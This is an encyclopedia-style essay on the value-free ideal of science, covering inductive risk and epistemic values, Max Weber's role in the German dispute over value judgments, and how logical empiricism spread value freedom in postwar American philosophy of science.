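# The value-free ideal of science and its critics

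## What the value-free ideal says

The value-free ideal is the norm that moral, political, social and other non-epistemic values should not influence how scientists gather and weigh evidence, or whether they accept a hypothesis based on it. On this view, a toxicologist who despises a chemical company and one who owns its shares should reach the same conclusion about its product from the same data. Most of the current literature starts from a formulation in the philosopher Heather Douglas's book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), which attacks the ideal. Douglas, as quoted in Kevin Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025), takes the ideal to require that the judgments internal to science, by which researchers evaluate and accept results, be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values".

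The value-free ideal is narrower than its name suggests. It holds that only epistemic values should play a role in scientific inference, and it leaves room for other values elsewhere in science. In *An Introduction to Values and Science* (2026), Elliott and Richards start from the common idea that science deals with how the world is and values with how people want it to be. They then point out that everyone applauds a cancer researcher who wants to save lives, even though that wish is about how the world should be. The ideal doesn't rule out such a motive, which is why Douglas, as Elliott and Richards report, considers the label "value-free" somewhat inaccurate.

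### Where in a study the dispute lies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes four stages at which values may affect research, a division that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Suppose a team wants to know whether an industrial solvent causes cancer. First, someone chooses the problem, in this case because workers breathe the solvent and a health agency will pay for the answer. The team then gathers evidence by giving rats the solvent at several doses and having pathologists classify the growths on the liver slides as benign or malignant. Next, the team decides whether the data warrant accepting the hypothesis that the solvent causes cancer. Finally, a regulator uses the result to decide whether to ban the solvent, limit it or leave it alone.

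Hardly anyone disputes that values belong in the first stage of research, choosing a problem, and the last, applying the results. A regulator who weighs the risk of tumors against the cost of a substitute cannot settle the question from rat studies alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that outside interests in the choice of problems may make science shallower and slow its progress in the long run, but that they also direct scientists to problems society needs solved. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept all of this.

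The dispute is over the two middle stages. Defenders of the ideal want to rule out cases where a pathologist calls a doubtful growth benign because a ban would eliminate jobs, or a team declares the solvent carcinogenic because it dislikes the manufacturer. Critics do not defend such conduct, but they argue that someone must decide how to classify doubtful growths and how much evidence is enough, and that the harm each kind of mistake would do bears on these decisions. This is the problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

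Both sides accept ethical limits on how scientists gather evidence. The team may not give the solvent to human volunteers and wait for tumors, even though the results would be far more informative than anything it can learn from rats. This rule restricts what evidence the team can collect, but it does not justify interpreting that evidence in a particular way. Matthew Brown, who attacks recent defenses of the ideal in *For Values in Science* (2024), notes there that people on all sides widely acknowledge such limits.

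### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

Scientists need standards to judge hypotheses, and the value-free ideal allows them to use epistemic values for this. An epistemic value (some authors say "cognitive value") is a quality that scientists prize as a sign of truth or a means to it. The usual examples are accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, explanatory power and simplicity. Non-epistemic, or "contextual", values include justice, public health, profit, piety and national prestige.

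Applying epistemic values still requires judgment. Suppose the team plots tumor rates against dose. A straight line passes near most of the points, while a complicated curve passes through all of them. The curve fits the data more accurately, but the line is simpler, and the data do not determine how to weigh accuracy against simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers tend to regard this kind of trade-off as benign, because they take both qualities to indicate that a theory is true.

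Two scientists can therefore both comply with the ideal and still disagree. In *The Constitutive Values of Science*, Hugh Lacey (1997) distinguishes two ways this happens. The scientists may rank the values differently, for example by disagreeing about whether explanatory power matters more than simplicity. Or they may agree on the ranking but disagree about how far a theory displays a given value, such as whether Copernican astronomy was fruitful enough, considering how badly it fitted the physics of its day. The ideal does not provide a mechanical procedure for choosing theories.

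Daniel Steel has tried to define epistemic values more exactly. As Elliott and Richards describe his proposal, an epistemic value is intrinsic if having it either constitutes the attainment of truth or is necessary for a statement to be true, and extrinsic if it helps inquirers reach the truth without being a mark of it. Internal consistency is intrinsic, since a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true. Ease of testing would be extrinsic, since many easily tested theories are false, but inquirers can discover this sooner. Critics such as Phyllis Rooney and Helen Longino dispute the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values, arguing that social values help determine which qualities scientists count as epistemic and how they apply them.

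### Is and ought

Part of the ideal's appeal comes from a point of logic that philosophers associate with David Hume: purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. *Lacey's Concept of Value-Free Science* (Vacura 2018) gives the example that the finding that cigarettes seriously damage health does not imply that people should not smoke unless we add the premise that they should seek to preserve their health. The value-free ideal depends more on the reverse principle, that a claim's being desirable is no reason to think it true. It would be good if the solvent were harmless, but that is not evidence that it is. The gap between "is" and "ought" does not prove the ideal correct, however, because it concerns only entailment, and no amount of rat data entails that the solvent causes cancer in people. A scientist who accepts that hypothesis has already gone further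 than logic alone would take her, and the ideal's defenders and critics disagree about what may properly guide that last step.

### An ideal and a factual thesis

The claim that scientists ought to keep non-epistemic values out of their reasoning is different from the claim that they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second claim the value-neutrality thesis, the thesis that scientists can, at least in principle, gather evidence and accept theories without making contextual value judgments. A person can accept either claim without the other. They may think that scientists could exclude moral values but that doing so would be irresponsible, or that scientists will never quite manage it but should keep trying.

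A long catalog of scientists whose politics colored their results does not refute the ideal, because an ideal can be worth aiming at even if no one fully achieves it. Surveyors should aim at accuracy even though none has ever measured a field perfectly. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean Science*, make the same point with world peace, which may be impossible to achieve even though disarmament and the calming of conflicts are possible and good. Brown, a critic of the ideal, agrees that whether anyone can achieve it does not settle whether it is worth pursuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a reasonable ideal must be attainable at least to some degree. That condition seems right, and it is modest. The value-free ideal would fail it only if efforts to exclude values made no difference or merely hid them.

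The ideal also does not concern what motivates scientists. The philosopher Zina Ward, whose scheme Elliott and Richards summarize, lists four ways values can be involved in a scientific choice: they may motivate it, justify it, cause it, or be affected by it. A toxicologist studying a solvent may work harder because her father died of liver cancer, and Brown observes that defenders readily admit such influences. They deny that her grief, or her concern for other workers, could help justify the conclusion that the solvent is dangerous.

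To defeat the ideal, a critic therefore has to show that scientists should not pursue it even if they could achieve it. Douglas, in *Values in Science* (2016), distinguishes three challenges. The descriptive challenge grew out of feminist critiques of how scientists have actually worked. The boundary challenge is that epistemic and non-epistemic values may not be separable. Only the normative challenge, which is based on inductive risk and scientists' responsibilities, is an objection to the ideal itself.

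Sheykh-Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023) argue in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal* that even the normative challenge may fall short. In their view, Douglas has found a conflict between value freedom and other ideals, which requires people to choose between them but doesn't discredit either. Keeping promises, for example, is still a good ideal when someone breaks a promise to take a stranger to hospital. The reply is fair but limited. If scientists had to set value freedom aside in most research with foreseeable effects on people's lives, it would survive as an ideal but guide little of the science that people argue about.

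### Lacey's three components

Lacey, whom Vacura counts among the main current supporters of value-free science, divides the idea into impartiality, neutrality and autonomy. In *As Formas Nas Quais As Ciências São E Não São Livre De Valores*, Lacey (2000) states the combined thesis that all three are, and ought to be, constitutive values of scientific practices and institutions.

Impartiality governs which theories scientists accept. Lacey defines it in the conclusion of *Is Science Value Free?* (1999): scientists accept a theory about some domain if and only if it displays the cognitive values to a high degree in relation to the appropriate data, by the most rigorous standards available. Of the three components, impartiality is the closest to the ideal in Douglas's sense, and Lacey treats the other two as dependent on it.

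Neutrality concerns what accepted theories imply and whom they serve. Vacura finds three requirements in it: accepting a theory commits no one to a value judgment, the theory is consistent with every viable set of values, and science as a whole can serve all such sets fairly evenly. A set of values is viable only if its factual presuppositions don't conflict with theories that scientists have impartially accepted. A finding that a solvent causes cancer is compatible with both free-market and socialist politics, but not with an outlook that holds that the solvent is harmless. The third requirement is by far the hardest to meet. Even if every result in a field were true and impartially established, the field could still be useful mainly to the companies that paid for it.

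Autonomy concerns institutions. It requires that scientists choose their own problems and methods, and decide who joins the profession and how to train them, with enough money and no outside interference. Vacura reports that Lacey recognizes that actual science is very different, since governments and firms often decide what gets studied because they pay for it. Autonomy thus extends to the first of the four stages, where most defenders of the value-free ideal accept outside values. One can give up much of autonomy, for example by letting the health agency pick the solvent, and still keep impartiality in full.

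### One ideal or several

Since authors draw these lines in different places, Elliott argues that several ideals share the one name. He sorts them by the three words in it. Under "values," they differ over whose values scientists should exclude. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann appear to read the ideal as a ban on the scientist's own values, so a team that let the exposed workers decide how cautious to be would comply with it, though the same team would violate the ideal as Douglas reads it.

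Versions of the ideal differ over what should be free of values. Elliott suggests that Bridgman and Polanyi, two twentieth-century scientists, may have wanted to keep social values out of even the choice of problems in basic research. Menon and Stegenga apply the ideal only to the inference from evidence to conclusion. Another version would keep values out of belief but allow them to influence acceptance. Accepting a claim here means taking it as a premise for further reasoning or action. A toxicologist could then keep values out of her opinion of the solvent and still consult them when she decides what to assume in advising a factory.

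An "ideal" may be a state to reach, an activity to engage in, or a working guideline. The differences matter in practice. Steel's definition of epistemic values might adequately describe a perfect state, but Elliott doubts that it can guide working scientists, because in the middle of an inquiry they often cannot tell which qualities will turn out to lead to the truth. He also points out that Douglas herself upholds one version of the ideal. She holds that social values should not affect the assessment of how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, but that they become relevant when scientists ask whether that much support is enough.

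Brown, who read the chapter before publication, is not persuaded. He grants that authors can define the key terms differently, but he regards the results as variants of a single all-or-nothing claim that non-epistemic values have no legitimate place in the internal reasoning of science. He therefore counts any supposed middle position as a rejection of the ideal, and he thinks people who propose to admit values within limits are answering a separate question about how to manage them. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* (2026), responds that Brown has assumed Douglas's account of what is central to research. He cites a recent alternative from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who asks only that epistemic values outrank all of a scientist's other values.

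Brown has the better case about how to use the term "value-free." If a view can count as value-free while letting concerns about public health influence which hypotheses scientists accept, the term has lost most of its meaning. Elliott himself concludes that new formulations would probably confuse more people than they helped. But Elliott is right that philosophers who reject the ideal in Douglas's form may still forbid scientists to treat wanting a claim to be true as evidence for it, and nearly all of them do.

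### Where specialists stand

Most philosophers who work on values in science now reject the ideal in its usual form. Brown describes a near consensus, and Elliott and Richards write that scholars widely accept that the ideal is untenable. All three are critics of the ideal, but Sikorski (2024), who defends it, similarly says in *Values, Bias, and Replicability* that philosophers generally regarded it as obsolete for about thirty years. He also sees them beginning to view it more favorably. Elliott and Richards name Lacey, Gregor Betz and Robert Hudson among the dissenters, along with a newer group, including Menon and Stegenga, that has tried to revive the ideal in modified form.

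Some critics have also stopped looking for a single replacement for the value-free ideal. In a call for papers for a special issue of *American Philosophical Quarterly* (deadline February 2026), Holman and Wilholt propose different ideals for the different jobs people want science to do, such as satisfying curiosity or informing regulators. They invite contributors to argue for keeping the value-free ideal for some of those jobs.

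*Gender and Scientists' Views about the Value-Free Ideal* (2018) reviews a small body of surveys that casts doubt on whether the ideal is the dominant view among scientists, though philosophers have often supposed that scientists themselves accept it. The paper also identifies important limitations in the earlier questionnaires.

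## Max Weber and the German dispute over value judgments

The sociologist Max Weber made the best-known early case for value freedom during a quarrel among German and Austrian economists in the years before the First World War. Germans call it the *Werturteilsstreit* (dispute over value judgments), and some count the positivism dispute of the 1960s as its second round. Weber argued that economists could not derive political goals from their science and should stop claiming to. His opponents had spent decades using economics to improve workers' lives and saw no reason to give up that work.

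### Economics in the service of reform

The quarrel took place mostly inside the Verein für Socialpolitik (Association for Social Policy), which Gustav Schmoller and other economists founded in 1872. Schmoller led the German historical school, whose members studied economies through their history and institutions and distrusted general theories built on self-interest. The Verein's founders opposed both the free-trade "Manchester" liberals and the Social Democrats. They wanted the state to protect workers by law, and they supported their case with large studies of living and working conditions.

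Schmoller was still chairman when the Verein met in Vienna in September 1909. In his opening speech, printed in the stenographic record *Verhandlungen des Vereins für Socialpolitik in Wien, 1909* (1910), he said the economy was changing so fast that every class and large firm was pursuing its own interest without restraint. He said the general interest had to keep coming first, and that the Verein had served it for 37 years and in nearly 150 volumes. He promised that its members would keep fighting for justice in social legislation and keep doing rigorous, impartial research, and he saw no tension between the two. He also recalled Bismarck telling him in 1875 that he, too, was really a "socialist of the lectern", the mocking name for the reforming professors, but had not yet found the time for it.

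### How the quarrel began

Weber belonged to the Verein's second generation. In 1904 he, Werner Sombart and Edgar Jaffé took over a leading journal, the *Archiv für Sozialwissenschaft und Sozialpolitik*, and Weber explained its policy in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). He asked how a journal that claimed to be purely scientific could also publish contributors who judged laws and recommended new ones. He answered that an empirical science can never give people binding norms for how to act, although it can do a good deal to criticize the norms they already hold.

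Weber also admitted that economists' ideals had long colored their findings about cause and effect, depending on whether a result helped or hurt those ideals. The value-free ideal in Douglas's sense forbids this. Weber treated it as a human weakness and said little more about it, because he was more worried about colleagues who hoped to build an "ethical" economics that would derive ideals from its own subject matter.

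In 1908 the argument spread to university politics when a congress of university teachers in Jena debated a resolution on academic freedom. Josephson (2004) recounts in *Lehrfreiheit, Lernfreiheit, Wertfreiheit* that the resolution's supporters blamed Catholic parties in Germany and Austria, which had recently forced an instructor in Innsbruck out of his post. Weber took part, and the debate continued in the newspapers. He was also angry that his friend Robert Michels, a sociologist, could not qualify as a lecturer at a German university because he was a Social Democrat. Josephson argues that Weber's campaign for value freedom must be understood in the context of these disputes over academic freedom.

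The open break came at the Verein's meeting in Vienna, where the Austrian economist Eugen von Philippovich gave the main report on "the productivity of the national economy." He judged an economy's productivity by how well it promoted the people's welfare. Sombart replied that nobody could establish scientifically what welfare includes. A teetotaler will deny that a vineyard is productive, and an atheist will see a waste of money in a new church that a believer counts as a gain in welfare. Sombart said economists made themselves ridiculous when one declared in the name of science that free trade was necessary and another said the same of tariffs. He proposed to define productivity as the quantity of goods that a given amount of labor yields. By this definition, a shoemaker who gets a better tool and makes two pairs of boots in the time he used to need for one has become more productive, whether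 or not anyone thinks the extra boots improve welfare.

Another speaker, Robert Liefmann, said he fully agreed with Sombart about value judgments and tried to define productivity in purely economic terms. Importers in Marseille had destroyed rice to keep its price up, and Philippovich called this unproductive. Liefmann answered that selling the rice would not have increased the people's welfare either, because the falling price showed that importers had put too much capital into rice. He concluded that private profitability and national welfare must coincide under free competition.

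Weber pointed out that many people would have been glad to eat cheap rice, and that Liefmann had counted only the interests of businessmen. His example was the Roman Campagna, where a handful of enormously rich landowners and tenants shared a near-desert with a few shepherds. They could all be content with their incomes, yet the land had room for masses of peasants who would together earn far more. Anyone who objected to this arrangement was already using a different idea of welfare from Liefmann's, though Liefmann sincerely believed that he had removed every value judgment from his definition.

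Weber then criticized his own association, the Verein, for often mixing "ought" into scientific questions, which he called the devil's work. He thought the problem began with earlier economists, who studied the pursuit of money as a motive but slipped into using it as the standard for judging people and institutions. The Verein's founders rightly showed that other motives mattered too, but they then repeated the mistake in reverse by using their facts to support ideals of their own.

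### The case for Schmoller's side

Philippovich gave the fullest reply in Vienna. He said it sounded odd to demand that economists study only what is, in a body that had published 130 volumes of facts in order to judge what ought to be. Its members had described the misery of the poor to ask whether it had to continue. He also pointed to the Austrian government's proposal for old-age pensions, which would cover all but 60,000 of the country's independent farmers. Someone had to work out whether the economy could bear this without more harm than benefit. If economists refused, he argued, the state could only give in to popular demands or ignore them.

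The Viennese writer Rudolf Goldscheid added that values do not go away when economists refuse to examine them. To economize is to get a useful effect from a given effort, so the idea of an economy assumes some standard of usefulness. He argued that if economists do not work out that standard openly, popular slogans will take its place unnoticed. He agreed with Weber that descriptive and evaluative work should be kept strictly apart, but he wanted normative economics to have equal scientific standing.

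Weber could accept much of this. He never wanted economists to avoid factual questions, such as whether a treasury can pay for pensions and who would lose by it. But whether the benefit is worth the harm is a value judgment, and Philippovich assumed a shared standard for making it that he had not justified.

Philippovich's point about measurement is harder to answer. He said that to compare three pairs of shoes with the toil of making them, an economist needs some third thing by which to measure both, and that the only candidate was social benefit. Sombart's ratio avoids this problem as long as the product stays the same. Once a factory makes fewer boots and more gloves, someone has to decide how many gloves are worth a boot. Market prices supply a ratio, but treating them as a measure of social benefit would repeat the step that Weber had just criticized in Liefmann. A value-free concept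 of productivity is therefore possible, but economists can use it to answer far fewer questions than governments were asking.

### The closed discussion and the later essays

The German Sociological Society, which Weber helped to found in 1909, wrote his position into its statutes. These committed the society to promoting sociology as a science and barred it from advocating any practical goal, whether ethical, religious or political. Speakers at its congresses broke the rule often enough that Weber eventually withdrew in frustration.

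The Verein's committee decided to debate the matter in private. Its members wrote statements in 1913, which the Verein printed for them alone, and they met in January 1914 without a stenographer. Most of them opposed Weber. He revised his own memorandum, removed the references to the Verein, and published it in 1917. An English version appears in Weber's *The Methodology of the Social Sciences* (1949). Its editor, Edward Shils, notes that by 1917 patriotic professors were using the authority of their disciplines to support political arguments about the war. The translators rendered *Wertfreiheit*, "value freedom", as "ethical neutrality", and *Max Weber and the origins of the idea of value-free social science* (1974) calls this a questionable interpretation and hardly a translation. Late in 1917 Weber discussed the same themes in a lecture to students in Munich, "Science as a Vocation".

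### Facts and evaluations

Weber uses "value judgment" to mean a practical evaluation that something people can influence is satisfactory or unsatisfactory. He demands that researchers keep such evaluations separate from the facts they establish, because there is a logical gap between "is" and "ought". The encyclopedia entry *Social Science, Value Free* says this gap is not a matter of degree. For example, a hundred more studies of factory work would bring an economist no closer to proving that the state should limit the working day.

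Weber denied that facts about morality can show what people ought to do. Some of his opponents hoped that a "realistic" science of ethics, which would trace how moral ideas arise and what effects they have, could do this. Weber compared such a science to a history of Chinese astronomy, which can explain how the astronomers worked and why they reached their results without showing that the results were correct.

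Weber also did not think that natural science could supply a standard of progress. Some of his contemporaries wanted to measure progress by how efficiently people used energy. In Vienna, Weber replied that human muscle uses about 40 percent of the energy it takes in, more than any machine then achieved, so by their standard every machine that replaced muscle was a step backward.

Sombart had argued from the fact that people disagree about values. He said economists could debate value judgments once someone had proved scientifically whether blondes or brunettes were prettier. Weber did not rely on disagreement, and remarked that people may agree more readily that a man is a scoundrel than specialists do about how to read a damaged inscription. He held that even complete agreement would not turn an evaluation into a finding, and he thought it was the job of science to question what convention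 treats as obvious. Weber's argument is better because it would stand even if Schmoller was right that moral judgments were converging, which would weaken Sombart's.

However, Weber sometimes claimed more than he needed to. In the 1904 essay, he calls judging the validity of ultimate values a matter of faith. This goes well beyond the claim that empirical science cannot settle such questions, since philosophers might still find better and worse reasons for holding a value. Weber's position also exposed him to Leo Strauss's later charge of nihilism.

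### Value relevance

Weber thought that values were still necessary in research, because there are endless facts and scholars have to choose among them. Following the philosopher Heinrich Rickert, he held that scholars pick out what is worth knowing by relating it to values, which he called value relevance. His own study of Puritanism and capitalism is an example. Capitalism matters to people who live under it, whether they admire it or hate it, so an industrialist and a socialist may both want to know where it came from. Their values explain their interest but do not determine whether Puritan beliefs encouraged capitalist habits, and both should be able to accept the same answer. Weber wrote that a sound proof in social science must convince even a reader in China, who may not share the ideals that prompted the question.

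Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi, in *The Role of Values in the Selection and Formulation of Scientific Problems*, connect value relevance with how scholars formulate problems as well as which ones they select. A historian of capitalism must decide which features of economic life to group under that word, and she will choose the ones that seem significant to her. Weber accepted this, and insisted only that once she has fixed her concepts, she must use evidence to determine what is true of the things they describe.

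### What science can say about values

Weber's separation of facts from values still lets scholars contribute a good deal to political arguments. In one of his examples, a group agrees that the propertied classes should pay for a larger army. Suppose its members propose a tax on land. An economist can first tell them whether the tax would raise enough money. If no available method would, she has criticized the goal indirectly by showing that it is pointless under present conditions. She can then describe possible side effects, such as landowners dismissing workers, and the group would have to decide whether it still wanted the tax. Weber adds that doing nothing also has consequences, and so favors some values at the expense of others.

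If a member of the group also believes that the state should never redistribute wealth, the economist can use logic to show him that his two demands conflict. She can also trace the demand for the tax back to the ultimate commitments behind it. One supporter may care about national power and another about sharing burdens fairly. They agree on the tax for now, but they will disagree about it as soon as someone finds an easier way to pay for the army. Weber thought that discussions of values were useful mainly because they revealed such differences.

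Weber said in Vienna that science can inform a decision up to the final yes or no, but that the answer itself is a matter of conscience or taste. He wrote in 1904 that an empirical science "cannot tell anyone what he should do", only what he can do and, sometimes, what he really wants. In 1917 he added that ethics cannot settle some of these choices either, such as whether justice requires giving talented people great opportunities or preventing them from profiting from their luck. Some people believe that one should act rightly and leave the outcome to God, while others hold themselves responsible for the consequences they could foresee. Weber thought that both positions were ethical and that no argument could reconcile them.

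### Preaching from the lectern

Weber treated whether professors should express political views in class as a separate question. He said the answer depends on what one thinks universities are for, not on logic. A professor could distinguish facts from values perfectly and still preach, provided he told his students each time he moved from one to the other. Weber regarded giving this notice as the bare minimum of intellectual honesty.

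Weber thought that professors should not preach at all, for reasons specific to the lecture hall. Students have to attend certain courses to get on in life, and they cannot contradict the lecturer. A professor is trained in his subject but not in prophecy, and he can publish his opinions in the newspapers like any other citizen. Of those who did preach, Weber found openly passionate lecturers such as the historian Heinrich von Treitschke the most tolerable, because their tone warned students to discount what they said. He thought the worst were lecturers who pretended to let the facts speak for themselves while steering students to a conclusion. In "Science as a Vocation" he says that a teacher's first task is to get students to recognize facts that are inconvenient for their own party. These arguments are strong for the lectures Weber knew, but weaker for a seminar in which students can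 argue back.

The dispute over value judgments also affected academic appointments. Schmoller held that Marxists and "Manchesterites" were unfit for university chairs, although he acknowledged their scientific achievements. Weber replied that if professors may preach, then every party, including the most extreme, must be allowed to do so. The German state would never allow that. Professors could not even freely discuss whether the monarch's position served the nation. Weber wrote that a university that permits only approved opinions becomes a theological seminary without the religious dignity. But if professors keep to their subjects, the authorities lose their excuse for asking about an applicant's politics.

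Weber's test case was an anarchist who applies to teach law. A leading jurist who opposed excluding socialists had said he would still exclude an anarchist, because anarchists deny that law has any validity. Weber thought this confused the question of what a legal system requires, given its rules and principles, with the question of whether there ought to be laws at all. Legal scholars work on the first question, and they no more have to answer the second than a physician has to prove that prolonging life is always desirable. An anarchist can therefore reason about contracts or criminal procedure as well as anyone. Weber argued that the anarchist might even do it better, because he stands outside the conventions his colleagues take for granted and may notice problems in the foundations of legal theory that they miss.

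Value freedom would thus have opened universities to people whom Schmoller wanted to keep out. In return, they would have had to keep their politics out of the classroom, which was a greater demand on them than on a conservative who shared the government's assumptions and hardly needed to preach. Weber knew this, and complained that supposedly neutral professors who spoke for the dominant interests had the best chances of promotion. He answered that people who only pretend to follow a rule do not discredit it. That is true, but it means that a university needs some anarchists to point out the assumptions that everyone else shares.

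### What Weber did not claim

Weber did not think that scholars should lack values. In the 1890s he himself wrote about farm workers in eastern Germany largely from the standpoint of the national interest. *Max Weber and the origins of the idea of value-free social science* records, however, that in his first report he held back his liberal dislike of the great landowners for the sake of objectivity. He told the Vienna meeting that he opposed mixing facts and values because he could not bear to see the highest questions that can move a human heart turned into technical questions about productivity, not because he thought little of questions about what ought to be.

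He did not think that scholars choose their topics neutrally either. When Goldscheid objected in Vienna that, without values, the effect of the weather on people's corns would be as good a research problem as any other, Weber replied that he had been saying the same for years. In 1917 he was still complaining that people raised this point against him. Hammersley (2017) observes that most scholars now reject Weber's position and argues that they do so largely because of misconceptions. This defence works against critics who show only that scientists have political commitments or study what they care about. It does not settle how much evidence a scholar should require before accepting a claim, about which Weber said very little. Presnyakov's *Max Weber on "Freedom from Value Judgments" and "Sobriety of Judgment"* likewise treats the logical separation of facts from values as necessary for objectivity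 but not sufficient.

Weber also denied that moderate views are more objective than extreme ones. He wrote in 1904 that the middle course is not truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the most extreme ideals of left or right. The Verein had placed itself between the liberals and the Social Democrats, which made it easy to mistake a view acceptable to sensible people on both sides for the scientific one. A politician may have a duty to compromise, but an economist who recommends a moderate tariff as the scientific answer to the dispute between free traders and protectionists has made a value judgment, and his students are less likely to notice it because it sounds reasonable.

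## How value freedom became the standard view after the Second World War

The logical empiricists did more than any other group to spread value freedom among English-speaking philosophers, although some of them gave values a larger role in science than the finished ideal allows. The movement began as discussion groups in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and hoped to make philosophy more scientific using modern logic. The Vienna Circle formed in 1924 around Moritz Schlick, a physicist and philosopher, and included the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, the physicist Philipp Frank and the economist Otto Neurath. Hans Reichenbach was the leading figure in Berlin. Many logical empiricists emigrated in the 1930s as fascism spread, and by the early 1960s their approach dominated philosophy of science in the United States.

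Neurath knew the earlier German dispute at first hand. He studied under Schmoller and was present in 1909 when Weber attacked the Verein, as Richardson (2009) recounts in *The Left Vienna Circle, Part 1*. *Sociopolitical Engagement and Scientific Value Freedom* (Uebel 2025) quotes a statement he wrote for the Verein's closed discussion, in which he allowed moral judgments into economics in two ways. An economist studying servitude could count people's moral indignation among its effects, along with their hunger. Once people had agreed on a moral principle, the economist could also ask whether the free market or some other system satisfied it best.

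### Value statements without factual content

Carnap held that a statement has factual content only if evidence open to everyone could in principle count for or against it. Evidence can show that prayers do not prevent hailstorms, to use his example from 1934, but no evidence could show that socialism is good in itself. He concluded that value statements of this kind express attitudes and are neither true nor false, a view philosophers call noncognitivism.

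The view covers only unconditional value statements. Scientists can test a statement like "Vaccination is good for preventing measles" because it describes how to reach a goal. Uebel points out that Weber made the same distinction without being a noncognitivist, since he did not deny that unconditional value judgments could be true. Both men were restricting what scientists may announce as a finding, and neither restriction determines how much evidence a scientist should demand before announcing one. People can therefore accept or reject the value-free ideal in Douglas's sense whether or not they believe in moral truths.

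Noncognitivism did not make its supporters indifferent to politics. The critic Oskar Kraus quipped that Carnap belonged in jail for holding it. Carnap answered in his autobiography that he had held the view for about thirty years and had cared intensely about moral and political problems all his life. He was a lifelong socialist, and Richardson notes that FBI agents questioned his friends in three American cities in 1954 and 1955.

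Neurath was even more active. In 1919 he served in the short-lived socialist government of Bavaria and presented its assembly with a plan to socialize the economy. He called his presentation "completely non-political", because he was only explaining how certain measures would affect people's housing, food and working hours. The authorities later arrested him, and the Austrian socialist Otto Bauer got him released by arguing that he had only been a technician.

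Neurath and Frank also let values into the choice of theories. They took up the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that scientists cannot test an abstract theory alone, since deriving a prediction from it requires other theories, such as theories about their instruments. If the prediction fails, scientists can change any of the theories involved, so incompatible theories can fit the same observations. Neurath said people then need an "auxiliary motive", a way of choosing that has no bearing on which theory is true. They could draw lots or ask which theory is more useful. In his example, several forecasts of the political situation fitted the facts equally well, and he recommended the one that gave the broadest base for collective action.

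This goes beyond what the value-free ideal allows, since a political aim helps decide which hypothesis people accept. However, Neurath used the aim to break ties between hypotheses, not as evidence for them, and it is debatable how often the evidence in real research leaves hypotheses tied.

Some historians have gone further and described Neurath, Frank, Carnap and the mathematician Hans Hahn as a "Left Vienna Circle" with a political philosophy of science. Richardson doubts that they had one. The main evidence for one is a 1929 manifesto, which Neurath wrote and Carnap and Hahn edited and signed. They claimed a kinship between their scientific outlook and efforts to reorganize economic life, but Richardson argues that this was a shared attitude, not a theory of how values enter research. They also accepted that some colleagues would prefer to stay on "the icy slopes of logic".

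Carnap and Neurath disagreed about the place of politics in philosophy. When the Vienna Circle debated what language scientists should use to report observations, Carnap said the choice was practical. Neurath replied that people should then choose a language as they choose a railroad route, by asking what would best serve the community. Carnap recalled that this impressed him, but he still thought political aims would spoil the purity of philosophical methods. Even Neurath called himself a neutral "social engineer" throughout his career. Late in life, when the American philosopher Horace Kallen raised the example of Nazi science, Neurath dismissed Nazi race theory as bad science but did not explain how researchers should handle their values.

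Richardson argues persuasively that the Vienna Circle never developed a political philosophy of science. But she accepts that both men left some room for politics where the evidence does not decide between theories. A person could thus be a logical empiricist without holding the value-free ideal that Americans later associated with the movement.

### Discovery and justification

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which scientists assess how well the evidence supports it. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves in the laboratory, and the dream is not evidence for or against it.

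Philosophers could turn Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification into an argument for value freedom by assigning everything social or moral to discovery. Justification would then consist only of logical relations between evidence and hypotheses, which leave no place for values. But the distinction implies only that the origin of a hypothesis does not settle whether it is justified. Someone must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. That decision is part of justification whether or not moral considerations bear on it, so a defender of the value-free ideal needs a separate argument to exclude them.

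Reichenbach did not want philosophers of science to ignore society. In 1952 an official at the new US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked him how it could help the field. In his reply, which Dewulf quotes in *The Institutional Stabilization of Philosophy of Science and its Withdrawal*, Reichenbach listed the logical analysis of science as one part of the field and the relations between science and society as another, including applications to education and social ethics. The logical empiricists had divided the work, and Reichenbach and Carnap left the second part to others. By the end of the 1950s hardly anyone was doing it. Neurath had died in 1945, and Frank, who continued his work at Harvard, had little chance to influence graduate students in philosophy.

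### Why American philosophers left social questions behind

Most historians of this period have tried to explain why philosophers of science stopped writing about society. The rise of the value-free ideal is a separate question, since a philosopher can work only on probability theory without believing that toxicologists should ignore the harm their mistakes may do. But the two are related, because the ideal was less likely to be criticized when few people studied the role of values in science.

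The historian George Reisch attributes the rise of value freedom to anti-communism. *Logical Empiricism, Politics, and Professionalism* (Edgar 2007) summarizes his evidence. Universities demanded loyalty oaths from professors, colleagues accused leading logical empiricists of communist sympathies, and the FBI investigated them. Kallen had argued since 1939 that Neurath's campaign for the "unity of science" was politically dangerous because calls for unity can stifle dissent. The Rockefeller Foundation stopped funding Frank's institute in 1955. Reisch argues that political pressure drove out Neurath's and Frank's kind of philosophy and left the more technical work of Carnap and Reichenbach. He does not say that philosophers consciously changed their work to protect themselves.

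Edgar agrees that this explains Frank's decline but doubts that it explains why nothing political replaced Frank's work. Carnap had already excluded political aims from philosophy in 1934, long before the Cold War, and the anti-communists did not object to political philosophy as such. Kallen and Sidney Hook, who had both once sympathized with socialism, wanted philosophers to promote science and individual freedom together, and Hook eventually received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. One would expect Cold War pressure to have helped such philosophers, yet they had almost no place in philosophy of science by the 1960s.

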